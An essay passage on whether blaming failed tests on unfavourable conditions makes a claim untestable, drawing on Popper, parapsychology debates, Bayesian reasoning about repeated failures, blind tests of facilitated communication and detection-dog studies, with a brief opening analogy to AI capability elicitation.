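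AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. They do this to avoid duplicated effort, but it also gives testers a record of what has failed. A critic who suggests a method from that record would have to explain why it should work now. AISI admits that elicitation is part science and part craft, and that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. So a thorough search with one model doesn't show which methods will be enough for the next.

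No checklist can rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet, so the claim that better elicitation would reveal an ability is as open-ended as the claim that a psychic would have succeeded in a better mood. The Naptime researchers avoided this problem by building a particular scaffold and running the model again. Lawsen blamed the failures on the length of the answers and the impossible puzzles. Those complaints were specific enough for other researchers to test, and they found that one explained much more than the other. Testers can't check the claim if its defender doesn't say which prompt, tool or amount of training would have made the difference.

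## The charge that the objection cannot be tested

Critics of psychical research and assisted typing have long argued that if defenders blame every failure on the test conditions, no result can ever count against the ability. They conclude that a claim defended this way is too vague to test.

### The critics' case

The usual name for this fault, unfalsifiability, comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he proposed that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He later illustrated the idea with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that both men needed to prove their daring,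 one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Observing the men can't test the theory, because it would fit whatever they did.

The astronomer Carl Sagan told a story about the same problem in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). A man says a dragon lives in his garage. His visitor sees nothing, and the man explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says the dragon floats. A heat sensor won't detect its heatless fire, and paint won't stick to it because it has no body. Sagan asked how such a dragon differs from no dragon at all.

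Defenders of disputed abilities start from a better position than the man with the garage, because there is something to explain. People saw Clever Hans tap out correct answers, and families read the sentences their children spell. But the defenders' position gets closer to his each time someone proposes a check and they find a new reason why it wouldn't work.

James Alcock, a psychologist at York University in Toronto, made this charge against psychical research in his 1987 paper *Parapsychology*, published in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He listed the terms that parapsychologists could use to explain away a disappointing result. They could call a score below chance "psi-missing" and a falling score the "decline effect", which one pair of researchers had counted as strengthening the case for psi. Mind-over-matter effects that appeared after a session ended were the "linger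 effect". Alcock pointed out that researchers who report a linger effect when they find one should also report when they don't. He suspected that the effect would then be no more common than expected by chance.

Alcock spent longest on the experimenter effect, the tendency of some experimenters to get positive results while others get none. He accepted the phrase as a description but objected that parapsychologists used it as an explanation, so that when a second experimenter couldn't repeat a result, they blamed that experimenter. Susan Blackmore, who looked for psi for years without finding it, recalled that many colleagues thought she was the reason, perhaps because she didn't believe in it enough. If her failures are the only evidence that she suppresses psi, this argument is circular. Alcock added that if these effects are properties of psi, their absence from an experiment should count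 against psi, but that parapsychologists never counted it that way.

Alcock did not think that a failed replication proves psi unreal. He allowed that psi might need some condition nobody had yet identified. More than thirty years later, Alcock (2020) wrote in *Parapsychology* that the field still had no demonstration that neutral scientists could repeat.

*When nothing else works*, an essay by critics of facilitated communication, makes the same charge against the theory that autistic people's bodies don't do what their minds intend. We can judge what other people think only from what their bodies do, including speaking and pointing. If an autistic person's movements are no guide to their thoughts, the essay argues, nobody can confirm or refute any claim about autistic people. This overstates the problem, because advocates do trust one movement, pointing to letters, and a blind test can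 check whether the speller is choosing the letters. But the theory does make contrary evidence easy to dismiss, because an advocate can accept a sentence as the speller's own and still blame a wrong answer on the body.

### The parapsychologists' side

In the same issue of the journal, the parapsychologists Rao and Palmer also discussed the experimenter effect in *The anomaly called psi*, though they were not replying to Alcock. They called the effect a legitimate concern and said its cause was not yet known. They thought the cause might be ordinary, such as subjects losing confidence when they notice that the experimenter expects nothing. Psychologists had found such influences in their own experiments. Rao and Palmer wanted more research, and offered to advise any qualified scientist, believer or not, who would run a psi experiment and publish the findings whatever the result.

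This answers part of Alcock's charge, because researchers can test whether an experimenter's manner matters. It doesn't answer his complaint about experimenter psi. He found it hard to imagine any kind of science if experimenters' own psi could change their data.

Rao and Palmer also pointed out that critics can make untestable claims. Some critics responded to good results by suggesting that the experimenter had cheated, which no experiment can completely rule out. Critics had said this about Helmut Schmidt, a physicist who studied whether people could influence random numbers. In 1986 Schmidt published an experiment that he could not have faked alone. In Texas, he prepared lists of numbers that would control a pendulum on a computer screen, and posted them to a professor at Syracuse University. For each list, a colleague of the professor's used a random generator to decide whether the subject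 should try for wide or narrow swings. The professor and his colleague swapped copies before Schmidt learned the targets. The subjects did well enough that chance alone would produce a result at least as good in only one experiment out of 200.

Rao and Palmer admitted that two of the three men could still have conspired. A critic who appeals to that possibility without evidence is doing what critics accuse the defenders of doing. Alcock did not do this; he thought this experiment looked well designed and wanted to see whether other researchers could repeat it, a condition they could meet.

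### Why blaming an assumption can be right

The charge also needs care because nobody can test a claim by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). To get a prediction from a theory, a physicist has to add auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine went further, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their others.

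By the same reasoning, a family that blames a failed blind test on the speller's nerves, instead of concluding that she can't write, makes no logical mistake. But the family needs evidence about her nerves besides the failure itself.

Astronomers once faced a similar choice. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Some wondered whether the law failed that far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris kept the law and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, as John Couch Adams did independently in England. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched for the planet from Berlin using Le Verrier's prediction, and on the first night he found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

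Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for Mercury, which also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit. He proposed another planet, close to the Sun, and astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, so this time Newton's law was at fault. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were reasonable when he made them, because in each case he told other people where to look.

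The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how such a search might never end. In a 1970 essay, he imagined an astronomer who explains a planet's errant orbit by predicting another, undiscovered planet. Nobody can find it, so he says it is too small for existing telescopes. When a larger telescope doesn't find it either, he says that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, and he says that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments. Anyone could test each excuse, yet the astronomer never gives up his theory. Lakatos concluded that we should judge the whole series of changes to a theory. He called a series progressive if the changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away the latest failure.

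Alcock himself gives an example of a good rescue. The theory that blood circulates required tiny vessels joining the arteries to the veins, and nobody could see any. Scientists kept the theory and kept looking, and microscopes eventually revealed the capillaries. Alcock thinks psi is different because no established findings require it and it would not solve any puzzle in physics or biology. Rao and Palmer would answer that their experiments are themselves a puzzle that needs explaining.

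This can be compared with one parapsychologist's explanation of a failed experiment on staring. Marilyn Schlitz, who believes in psi, and Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, ran three joint studies to test whether the electrical activity of people's skin changes when someone in another place watches them on a monitor. In the first two studies, each of them tested half the participants. Schlitz's group gave a significant result both times, though it is unclear whether the second result went in the same direction as the first. In the third study, they separated the jobs of running the session and staring, and found nothing significant.

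The Psi Encyclopedia article on experimenter effects suggests that Wiseman's negative psi cancelled out Schlitz's positive psi in the third study, because he now had a part in sessions that she ran. Nobody predicted this, and the only evidence of Wiseman's negative psi is the result it is supposed to explain. The explanation also fits the study badly, because no combination of the two people and the two jobs gave a significant result. The researchers used every combination, which would include sessions where Schlitz did both jobs, as she had before. A quarter of the sessions might be too few to detect a weak effect, but they don't support the explanation.

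Stephen Braude, a philosopher who accepts psi, thinks critics worry too much about falsifiability. Braude (2016) grants that nobody could strictly refute the idea that powerful psi operates unnoticed in everyday life, since a car crash caused by psychic means might look exactly like any other. But he says the same is often true of claims about other people's feelings. If a friend denies being angry with you, he may be telling the truth or too angry to admit it. People still judge by looking for the simplest explanation of everything the friend does, and some people are good at it.

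Braude is right that a belief can be reasonable even if no single observation would refute it. But we can judge whether a friend is angry because angry people are more likely to do things such as ignore messages, and because we often find out later whether we were right. Nobody has learned to recognise a psychic car crash in this way. Still, his comparison suggests that asking how much more likely a result would be if a claim were true is more useful than asking whether the result refutes the claim.

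### How much a failure should count

Suppose that 200 people claim an ability and half of them have it. They take a blind test that people with the ability pass 90% of the time and people without it pass 5% of the time by luck. Ten of the people with the ability will fail, along with 95 of the others. Only ten of the 105 people who fail have the ability, so failing lowers a person's chance of having it from 50% to about 10%.

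If stress cuts the pass rate of the genuine people to 30%, 70 of them fail, along with the same 95 others. Someone who fails then still has about a 42% chance of being genuine, so defenders are right in this case that one failure shows little. Repeated failures are stronger evidence. If a genuine person passes with probability *p*, then after *n* independent failures the odds that the person is genuine are ((1 − *p*)/0.95)^*n* to 1. With a pass rate of 30%, ten failures reduce the chance to about 5%.

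If stress cuts the pass rate to 5%, genuine people do no better than the others, and the test can't tell them apart.

| How often a genuine person passes | Chance of being genuine after one failure | After ten independent failures | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | almost zero | 95% |
| 30% | 42% | 5% | 86% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who says that the test destroys the ability is claiming that the bottom row is correct. In that row a pass is only luck, so they can't cite one as evidence of the ability. If they do cite a pass, they are admitting that people with the ability can sometimes pass the test, and then failures count as evidence against it.

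A more careful defender could say that stress often, but not always, hides the ability. Based on the middle row, this defender can treat a pass as strong evidence and one failure as weak evidence, but must also count every test. A genuine person in that row should pass about three tests out of ten. Three passes and seven failures would raise the chance that someone is genuine from 50% to about 96%. One pass and nine failures would lower it to about 28%, so mentioning only the pass would be misleading.

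These sums are correct only if the ten failures are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose that being tested by strangers always overwhelms seven genuine people in ten, who then pass only by luck, while the other three pass 90% of the time. The average pass rate is still about 30%, and one failure still lowers the chance that the person is genuine to 42%. But nine more failures only lower it to about 41%, because after the first failure we already know that this person, if genuine, is probably one of those who are overwhelmed and would keep failing the same test.

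Defenders can fairly object when critics cite many failed tests that could all have the same cause. Critics can respond by changing the suspected cause between tests, for instance by using a familiar tester. But some suspected causes cannot be changed. If people all over the world suppress psi with their own minds, as Kennedy suggested, every experiment ever run could have failed for that reason.

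Passes can share a cause too. If the symbols show faintly through the backs of the cards, ten good scores with those cards are little better as evidence than one. The 5% in these calculations covers only luck, and people without the ability would pass more often if there were a leak or a recording error.

The starting figure of 50% is only for illustration. Alcock observed that most sceptics want psi proved beyond reasonable doubt because it would overturn so much of science. They would therefore start much lower and need more passes. Rao and Palmer replied to this kind of demand that no amount of evidence can move someone who starts at zero. Such a critic's position is as untestable as the claim about the dragon.

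### What makes the objection testable

The objection can be tested, but only if its defender states it before the result is known. The chances of passing and failing add up to 100%, so anyone who says that a failure was to be expected must also say that a pass would have been surprising. A defender who waits for the result can assume the 90% pass rate if the subject passes and the 5% rate if the subject fails, and then no set of results can count against the ability.

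An explanation thought of after a failure can still be good if its proponents commit to it before the next test. Le Verrier proposed a new planet only because Uranus had already strayed from its predicted orbit, but he said where the planet was before Galle looked for it.

Testers can also address likely excuses in advance. Hyman (2005), in *From the archives*, describes a failed replication by experienced parapsychologists who followed the original experiments as closely as they could and used some of the same equipment. They included enough subjects and trials to detect the effect, and looked for the secondary effects as well as the main ones. Hyman, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, argues that nobody can easily blame the failure on a small sample, a changed method or the wrong experimenters.

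The objection also has to specify the condition clearly enough that someone who doesn't know how the subject scored can tell whether it was present. Rao and Palmer, for example, try to explain why Schmidt got good results when an earlier team with another machine did not. They say that Schmidt chose subjects who had done well in preliminary tests and the earlier team didn't. Anyone can check that from the reports and select subjects in the same way. They also say that the psychological conditions differed markedly, which is much harder to check unless they name the conditions. "The atmosphere was wrong" would be even vaguer, since someone could find fault with the atmosphere of almost any test afterwards.

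Someone who defends the objection has to name a test they would accept. An advocate of assisted typing might accept one with the speller's usual helper, in a familiar room, after several weeks of practice. They might agree beforehand that if the speller names only the pictures the helper has seen, the helper is probably choosing the words. Some advocates would refuse because they believe that hiding the picture from the helper disables the speller. They could name a different test, such as typing with nobody nearby. An advocate who turns down every test could still be right about the speller, but other people would have no way to find out.

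Critics should likewise say what positive result would change their minds. Rao and Palmer suggested that a critic join Schmidt's experiment as an experimenter, so that nobody could fake the data without the critic noticing or taking part. They were curious how critics would react if the experiment succeeded.

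## What the errors look like

Stress and a missing cue should lead to different mistakes. A speller who is too anxious to control her arm or find a word may type nothing, type slowly or hit the wrong keys. She may also type a wrong word, but it should be unrelated to anything the helper has seen. If the helper has been choosing the letters, the answers should match what the helper believes, even when the helper is wrong.

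The simplest blind test can't show this difference well. If the helper sees no picture, nonsense could come from a frightened speller or from a helper who doesn't know the answer. Testers learn more if they show the helper a different picture. Suppose they use 20 pictures, and stress makes the speller name one of them at random. About one answer in 20 will match the helper's picture by chance. Five matches in 20 answers would be hard to explain by stress, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one such test in 300.

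### When helper and typist saw different pictures

The best-known test of this kind took place at the O. D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, where staff began using FC in 1991. Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson, Raymond Paglieri and Allen Schwartz published the results in 1993. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a critic's account that quotes their paper at length, the four researchers fully expected to find at least some objective evidence that the messages were genuine.

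The researchers chose 12 autistic typists who seemed to be doing well. All could reliably type at least single words with their helpers, and nine regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The nine helpers believed firmly in the method. They told the typists that the experiment would show other people that the words were the typists' own, and all 12 typed, with a helper, that they agreed to take part. The researchers also asked parents, guardians or a consent committee for permission, which was sensible because the helpers may have written the typists' replies.

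The pictures showed everyday objects, and the typists had time to get used to the room. In some trials only the typist saw a picture, and the helper supported the typing as usual. In others only the typist saw the picture, and the helper could give encouragement but no physical support. In the remaining trials both saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones.

Judges unfamiliar with facilitated communication scored 180 trials and found no clearly correct answers for the typist's picture. The typists did respond, but some answers were unintelligible, some were correctly spelled words unrelated to the picture, and some described what the helper had seen. According to a summary from SUNY Cortland, when the typist and helper saw different pictures, the only "correct" labels were for the helper's picture.

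The critic's account doesn't include the number of answers that matched the helper's card, so we can't repeat the calculation about luck with real numbers. The unrelated words could be a helper's guesses or the mistakes of someone who can't find the right word. But someone who has trouble finding words should sometimes produce a near miss, such as "shoe" for a boot, and sometimes the right word. That trouble doesn't explain why the helper's picture was the only one that anyone named correctly.

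The researchers also recorded messages that the pairs typed spontaneously between trials. If the room or the cameras had made typing impossible, these messages should have stopped too. An advocate could reply that only the questions caused stress, since chatting is easier than naming a picture on demand. That stress might explain a wrong answer or no answer, but not an answer that matched the helper's card.

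Wheeler's team called the results "unusually dramatic, consistent, and very clear" and concluded that the helpers were controlling the typing. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi later tested all 11 children who used FC in two schools in a small Finnish city. The children had used the method for one to three years, but the researchers could not validate it for any child or helper, and the content of the messages showed that the helpers had strongly influenced them.

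### How a helper can write without knowing it

The helpers at O. D. Heck were devastated by the results and apparently hadn't known how much they were contributing. Anyone who accepts the results therefore has to explain how a person can spell out a sentence and sincerely believe that somebody else wrote it. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) asked both why people give sensible answers when they are trying not to contribute and why they then credit those answers to someone else.

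In the first experiment, 64 Harvard students were asked to answer yes/no questions as randomly as possible. They got 82% of the easy questions right, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and 54% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, some students could win $50 for the most random answers. The prize made no difference to how often they were right, but the students offered it thought they had got only 52% right when they had got 64%.

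The researchers then set up a simple imitation of FC. Each of 19 students put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a partner rested two fingers on top. The students' job was to sense the partner's tiny finger movements and press whichever key the partner wanted. The partner was working for the researchers and heard only the question numbers, not the questions. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right. When the researchers asked who had influenced the answers, the students gave the partner 36% of the credit on average. Every student gave the partner some credit, and six gave the partner more than half.

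The correct answers are not very surprising, because the researchers had encouraged students to guess if they felt nothing, and students could sensibly guess that a partner knows how many months there are in a year. Those who assumed that the partner knew the easy answers got more of them right. The credit students gave the partner is more revealing, because the partner had contributed nothing.

The students' beliefs about FC also affected how much credit they gave. Another 66 students first watched one of two films that the researchers had cut from the same documentary, one making FC look widely accepted and the other debunking it. Students who saw the favourable film gave the partner 41% of the credit, while those who saw the critical one gave 24%. They were also more likely to report feeling a pulse from the partner's finger just before they answered. The films made no difference to how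 many questions the students got right.

Touch was not essential either. In the last experiment, some students only tried to empathise with a partner who sat nearby. They got 94% of the easy questions right and still gave the partner 32% of the credit.

Typing a paragraph is much more complicated than pressing "yes" or "no". Wegner and colleagues accept that the small involuntary movements people make when thinking about an action, like those that guided Clever Hans, seldom produce anything long or complicated. They suggest that the helper writes with ordinary voluntary movements but misjudges whose they are. People work out who did something partly from what they believe about the situation, so a helper who expects the typist to write can easily conclude that the typist did. The experiments fit this theory, but nobody in them wrote a message.

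The theory applies most directly when the helper's hand is on the typist's. With a letterboard, the speller points with their own finger, so the helper would have to guide it by moving the board or giving some other signal. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, another critical essay, cites a 1997 study in which Kezuka closely observed a helper at work. The helper's fingers moved above the chart, their head wavered and their eyes stopped near the correct answer.

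In 1992, Janyce Boynton was working in Maine as the FC helper for Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old who did not speak, when the two typed allegations of abuse. The authorities removed Wheaton from her home, and a judge ordered a controlled test of the typing. Neurosense, which interviewed Boynton, reports that the test showed the allegations were not Wheaton's and that Boynton had unknowingly influenced them. According to The NESS (2012), Boynton had followed published guidelines for avoiding self-deception.

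In The Daily Orange's *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016), Boynton recalls feeling that she was the only person Wheaton trusted. This made her protective, and she began to wonder about abuse. When the accusation appeared on the keyboard, it shocked her and seemed to confirm her fears. "It's a circle," she said. According to McGill University, such a suspicion might start when a child becomes aggressive, perhaps through illness or lack of sleep, and the helper has heard in training that some clients will turn out to be victims of abuse.

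Boynton was looking back after many years, and she has long warned people against the method, but the court's test supports her account. It also shows why testers should not look only for answers that the helper knows to be true. A helper can pass on a mistaken suspicion just as easily, so testers can also identify cueing by giving the helper a false belief and checking whether the answers match it.

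### Alerts where handlers expected a scent

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, did this with detection dogs. They had 18 certified police teams search four rooms of a church, twice each. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, but they told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of the scents their dogs were trained to find, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the scent's location.

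One room had only the red paper. Another had hidden sausage and tennis balls, which might interest a dog, and a third had the paper and these decoys in the same place. The fourth had neither. Every alert was therefore wrong, and the handlers reported 225 of them. Only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert, according to *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011), an article critical of police dogs.

The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but their positions did. In rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and more than at the sausage and tennis balls on their own. Searches without any alerts were more common in rooms without paper. The handlers believed that any room might contain a scent, which could explain why they reported alerts in all of them, and in rooms with paper they also had a particular spot in mind.

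Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, found faults in the design. To make the story convincing, the researchers had briefly carried containers of marijuana and gunpowder into every room, so the dogs may have smelled traces, and there was no unexposed room for comparison. Some handlers also thought the dogs were responding to saliva left by earlier dogs. Traces or saliva could account for some of the false alerts, but neither easily explains why so many were at the red paper.

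A more serious limitation is that the observers recorded where the handlers said their dogs had alerted, rather than judging the dogs' behaviour themselves, and nobody filmed the searches. A handler may have slowed down or stared at the paper, prompting the dog to sit there. Or the handler may have mistaken a passing sniff for an alert. A handler could even have reported an alert that never happened. UC Davis reports that Lit wanted someone to repeat the study with video cameras.

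In all these cases the handler's report followed the handler's belief, so someone whose car the police search because of an alert has the same complaint in each. But the remedies differ. A handler who cues the dog has to change how he moves, while one who misreads the dog needs a clearer trained response to look for. The study also can't show that the dogs were bad at finding drugs or explosives, because none were present.

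Many handlers were angry at being deceived. NPR reports that trainers denounced the study's methods and that Lit could not get their cooperation for further research. She called the study "a real career-ender". The handlers' anger is understandable, and nobody plants misleading red paper for them in real work. But if a scent really had been under the paper, nobody could have told whether an alert there came from the dog's nose or the handler's belief.

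Handlers also start real searches with beliefs about where drugs are. One police officer told NPR that dogs mainly confirm what officers already suspect, and that officers get an alert about 99% of the time because they already know what is in the car. That may often be true, but a dog that responded only to its handler's suspicions would produce the same figure.

Later research found less influence. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, had 59 teams search three areas, the last of which contained no target. They told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets in total and told the others nothing. The two groups gave similar numbers of false alerts, but both also reported afterwards that they had been equally inclined to expect a target in the last area. Many teams had missed an earlier target without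 knowing it, so even the informed handlers may have thought one was left to find. The experiment therefore did little to change the handlers' beliefs, whereas Lit's team had given its handlers a particular place to suspect.

In a second experiment with 53 of the teams, DeChant knew where the target was and either watched the teams or faced the wall. The teams were about equally accurate either way, which suggests that her watching gave them little help. The experiment did not test what happens when the handler has a false belief.

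### How advocates explain the matches

Some advocates of assisted typing accept that spellers sometimes type what the helper saw, but explain it in other ways. Janie and John Burke suggest that a speller under intense stress follows the nearest cue. This fits the answers at O. D. Heck better than anxiety alone does.

But if this explanation is right, a helper's cues can steer the typing, and the helper would presumably give the same cues in relaxed conversation. The explanation also implies that typed messages are least reliable when the speller is most distressed, for example when she seems to be describing abuse.

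To separate this stress reflex from ordinary cueing, testers could block the cues while the speller is calm. If her helper normally holds the board she points to, they could put it on a stand and place a screen between her and the helper, while still letting the helper know the answer. She should keep spelling correctly if cues take over only under stress, but not if they have been guiding her all along. The screen might itself upset her, so testers could give her time to get used to it and include trials in which it has a window.

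When a helper holds the speller's hand, touch can carry cues that a screen doesn't block. Testers could instead show a calm speller and her helper different pictures. If the Burkes are right, she should name the picture she saw despite the contact.

*The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast that the film-maker Ky Dickens launched in 2024, suggests telepathy as another explanation. It presents nonspeaking people who seem to spell words and numbers that only a parent or teacher has seen. On this view, a speller who types the helper's word may have read the helper's mind, so an answer that critics regard as a sign of cueing becomes evidence of a second ability.

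Mind-reading would explain how a typist could know what was on the helper's card, but not why none of the typists at O. D. Heck clearly named their own card, which was in front of them and which the helpers had asked them to name. A defender would have to add that the typists could not tell the helper's thoughts from their own. But then their messages might also be the helper's thoughts, as sceptics have long argued.

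Spellers' own typed statements can't settle this. *Do FCed individuals have telepathic superpowers*, another critical essay, points out that when two people select letters together in uncontrolled conditions, nobody can tell how much each contributes. This applies to typed claims of both telepathy and authorship.

To distinguish mind-reading from cueing, a tester could show the parent a randomly chosen word in another room, out of sight and hearing, while a different helper who doesn't know the word supports the speller. The speller should still be able to type the word if she can read the parent's mind, but should do no better than chance if she has been relying on cues.

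The explanations also lead to different expectations when the speller and helper look at different pictures:

| Explanation | Speller tense, cues can reach her | Speller calm, cues can reach her | Speller calm, cues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress alone | Silence or random errors | Speller's picture | Speller's picture |
| Stress reflex | Helper's picture | Speller's picture | Speller's picture |
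| Ordinary cueing | Helper's picture | Helper's picture | Neither picture |
| Mind-reading | Helper's picture | Helper's picture | Helper's picture |

The first column doesn't distinguish between the last three explanations, so a match in a tense test doesn't by itself refute the Burkes. The table also simplifies ordinary cueing by leaving out spellers who can name pictures on their own. Blocking the cues may let such a speller give the right answer for the first time.

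### What the errors cannot show

Two of the children in the Finnish test had already shown that they could write a little on their own, and they did worse with FC. This fits the idea that a helper can override a child's real ability. A tester who saw only the assisted answers would have underestimated these children.

When a speller's answers match the picture the helper saw, this is good evidence that the helper chose the words, but it reveals little about what the speller would have written or how much language she understands. The typists at O. D. Heck also failed to name the pictures without physical support, which is some evidence that they could not do that task. But a person may understand a word without being able to say it, type it or point to it on request.

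Brain imaging offers some evidence of understanding that doesn't depend on a helper's hand. In the summer 2026 issue of *Autism Spectrum News*, Isaiah Grewal, Morgan Barense and Karen Chenausky report that their team used a scanner to locate language networks in the brains of two minimally speaking autistic adults. The team also measured blood flow in the outer brain with a cap that shines infrared light through the scalp, and got usable data from 17 nonspeaking participants during tasks such as listening to clear and distorted speech. Many showed activity consistent with understanding the sentences they heard.

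The team calls these two studies "far from definitive". Activity of this kind doesn't show how much of a sentence someone understood, and they say imaging can only supplement direct tests of comprehension. They add that traditional tests usually underestimate people who have trouble controlling their movements. Even clear proof that a person understands speech would not show that she wrote the messages typed with her helper.

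## Whether the ability returns when a blind test is made friendly

Testers can change one condition at a time to find out whether strangers, odd equipment or distrust make people with a real ability fail. They can keep the test blind but remove the condition that defenders blame, for instance by having someone the child knows run the test at school. If that condition caused the failures, scores should rise. Testers can also keep the condition but let the helper see the answer, and scores should then stay low if the condition was the cause.

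### The matched open condition

Pfungst also ran trials that differed from the blind ones only in that the questioner could see the number. The same comparison works for typing with a helper. Suppose a woman names one of 20 pictures that her helper hasn't seen and, the same morning with the same observers in the room, 17 of 20 that the helper has seen. Her family says the observers frightened her. But if she typed the 17 names herself, she can name pictures in front of those observers. The family can therefore blame the observers for her blind score only by accepting that the helper supplied the 17 names.

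Testers have to match the two kinds of trial carefully. A typist may be tired by the end of a session, so testers should mix the blind trials with the others or put them in the middle. Both kinds should also use equally hard pictures, ideally the same ones.

Even a well-matched comparison can't rule out an explanation that applies only to the blind trials. For example, not knowing the answer might make the helper anxious, and the typist might sense it. Testers can keep the helper equally confident throughout by showing them a picture every time, without mentioning that it is sometimes the wrong one.

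The argument that a helper needs to know the intended word to catch slips is harder to answer. A helper who has seen the wrong picture may treat correct letters as slips and prevent them. But a helper who can turn a right answer into a wrong one is choosing at least some of the letters.

### A comfortable test in two Finnish schools

Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi tried to make a blind test as natural as possible in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (2014), and designed it to address Biklen's objections to earlier tests. The 11 children tested were aged 7 to 15 and had severe disabilities. School staff thought six of them had normal or superior intelligence because of what they typed with help.

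One of the researchers was the school speech therapist, who had already worked with all the children and their helpers. She ran the tests like ordinary therapy sessions, usually in her own room. Each session lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and she stopped if the child or helper seemed uncomfortable. The helpers were the classroom assistants whom the schools considered most successful, and all but one regularly typed with the child they were helping. The therapist used no screens to block the helper's view. When she showed a child something, the helper closed their eyes or the therapist held it where the helper couldn't see it.

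She first showed some less familiar objects, such as a stapler, to both child and helper, and they typed 93% of the names correctly. Next she showed everyday objects, such as a ball and a watch, to the child alone, and they got 2% right. Finally, she showed the everyday objects to both, and they got 83% right. Tiredness can't explain the low score, because the blind trials came between the open ones. The difficulty of the words can't explain it either, because almost all the objects in the blind trials were the same as those in the open trials that followed.

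| Task | Correct when the helper knew the answer | Correct when the helper did not |
|---|---|---|
| Naming everyday objects | 83% | 2% |
| Copying written words | 64% | 3% |
| Naming pictures | not tested | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | not tested | 0 of 35 |

In the picture-naming task, the helpers had pictures of their own and didn't know that the children's were different. All 34 answers were wrong, and 13 of them mentioned something that appeared only in the helper's pictures. Anxiety about not knowing the answer can't explain this, because the helpers had no reason to doubt that they knew it.

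The researchers also allowed for trouble finding words. They accepted near misses, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife, and in one task they asked only for a rough description of a picture. When the picture showed a sleeping rabbit, they gave the helper only the word "sleeps". Three of the typed answers described a girl sleeping, and none mentioned a rabbit.

Across all these tasks, the pairs were right in 81 of 100 trials when the helper knew the answer and in 3 of 190 when the helper didn't. One of those three correct answers was "pocketknife", an object the helper had seen in an earlier trial. The pair had also just typed "pocketknife" when the child was looking at a ball.

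In these sessions, the therapist named ten pictures one at a time, and eight of the ten children who took this test pointed to every picture correctly without help. The test conditions had therefore not stopped them from understanding a request or controlling a finger. But only two children could point to the letters she named, though children who failed this task had been typing full sentences with help.

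The therapist also asked children to type their own names while the helper's eyes stayed closed. None succeeded, though every helper knew the answer. The therapist then turned the paper keyboard face down, and seven of nine children kept tapping at the blank side. A defender could say that a helper who can't see the keyboard can't steady a hand properly, but the children's own eyes were open, and a child who was choosing letters should have noticed that there weren't any.

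Nobody checked how consistently the therapist followed the procedure, a helper could have peeked, and the therapist knew the answers. But peeking or cues from the therapist would have raised the blind scores, which were close to zero. An advocate might say the children sensed her doubts, since she had never used FC with them, but they presumably would have sensed them in the open trials too.

Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock had found a similar result in *An Experimental Analysis of Facilitated Communication* (1995). They tested seven pairs of typists and regular helpers in familiar settings. As well as naming pictures, the typists described activities they had just taken part in, which is closer to ordinary conversation. The helper sometimes knew what the typist had seen or done, sometimes had no information and sometimes had false information. The pairs gave correct answers only when the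 helper had the correct information, and they typed the false information when the helper had been given that instead.

### Blind tests that typists passed

Saloviita and colleagues cite a 2001 review by Mark Mostert, who concluded that support for FC came only from studies in which the helper had access to the answer. This doesn't quite fit three 1996 studies that advocates often cite, in which the researchers tried to keep the answer from the helper, though critics dispute how well they succeeded.

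*Investigation of Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Donald Cardinal, Darlene Hanson and John Wakeham, describes the largest friendly blind test. The researchers thought earlier typists had failed partly because they had too little practice with the test, so they had 43 students in ten classrooms make about 3,800 attempts over six weeks. Each time, someone showed the student a word from a list of 100 while the helper was out of the room. The helper then came in and supported the student's typing. The researchers reported that some students could pass on accurate information this way, and that extensive practice could partly explain why they succeeded where others had failed.

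In *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?* (2026), Janyce Boynton, the former helper whose own typing failed a court's test, objects that the helpers in the study had access to the list. The list could be very useful to a helper if the student supplied a letter or two. Few common words begin with "sh", so a helper who felt the student reach for those letters could finish the word without realising it. The list would be less useful to a helper who was only guessing, since one guess in 100 would be right, or about 38 in 3,800 attempts.

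The recorders are a bigger problem. Boynton points out that they showed the students the words and then stayed to write down what the students typed. A recorder might lean forward or start writing when the right letter came up, much as Hans's questioners moved their heads at the right number. Six weeks of practice would give a student and helper plenty of time to learn such signals, so improvement doesn't show whether the students were getting better at the task or at following cues.

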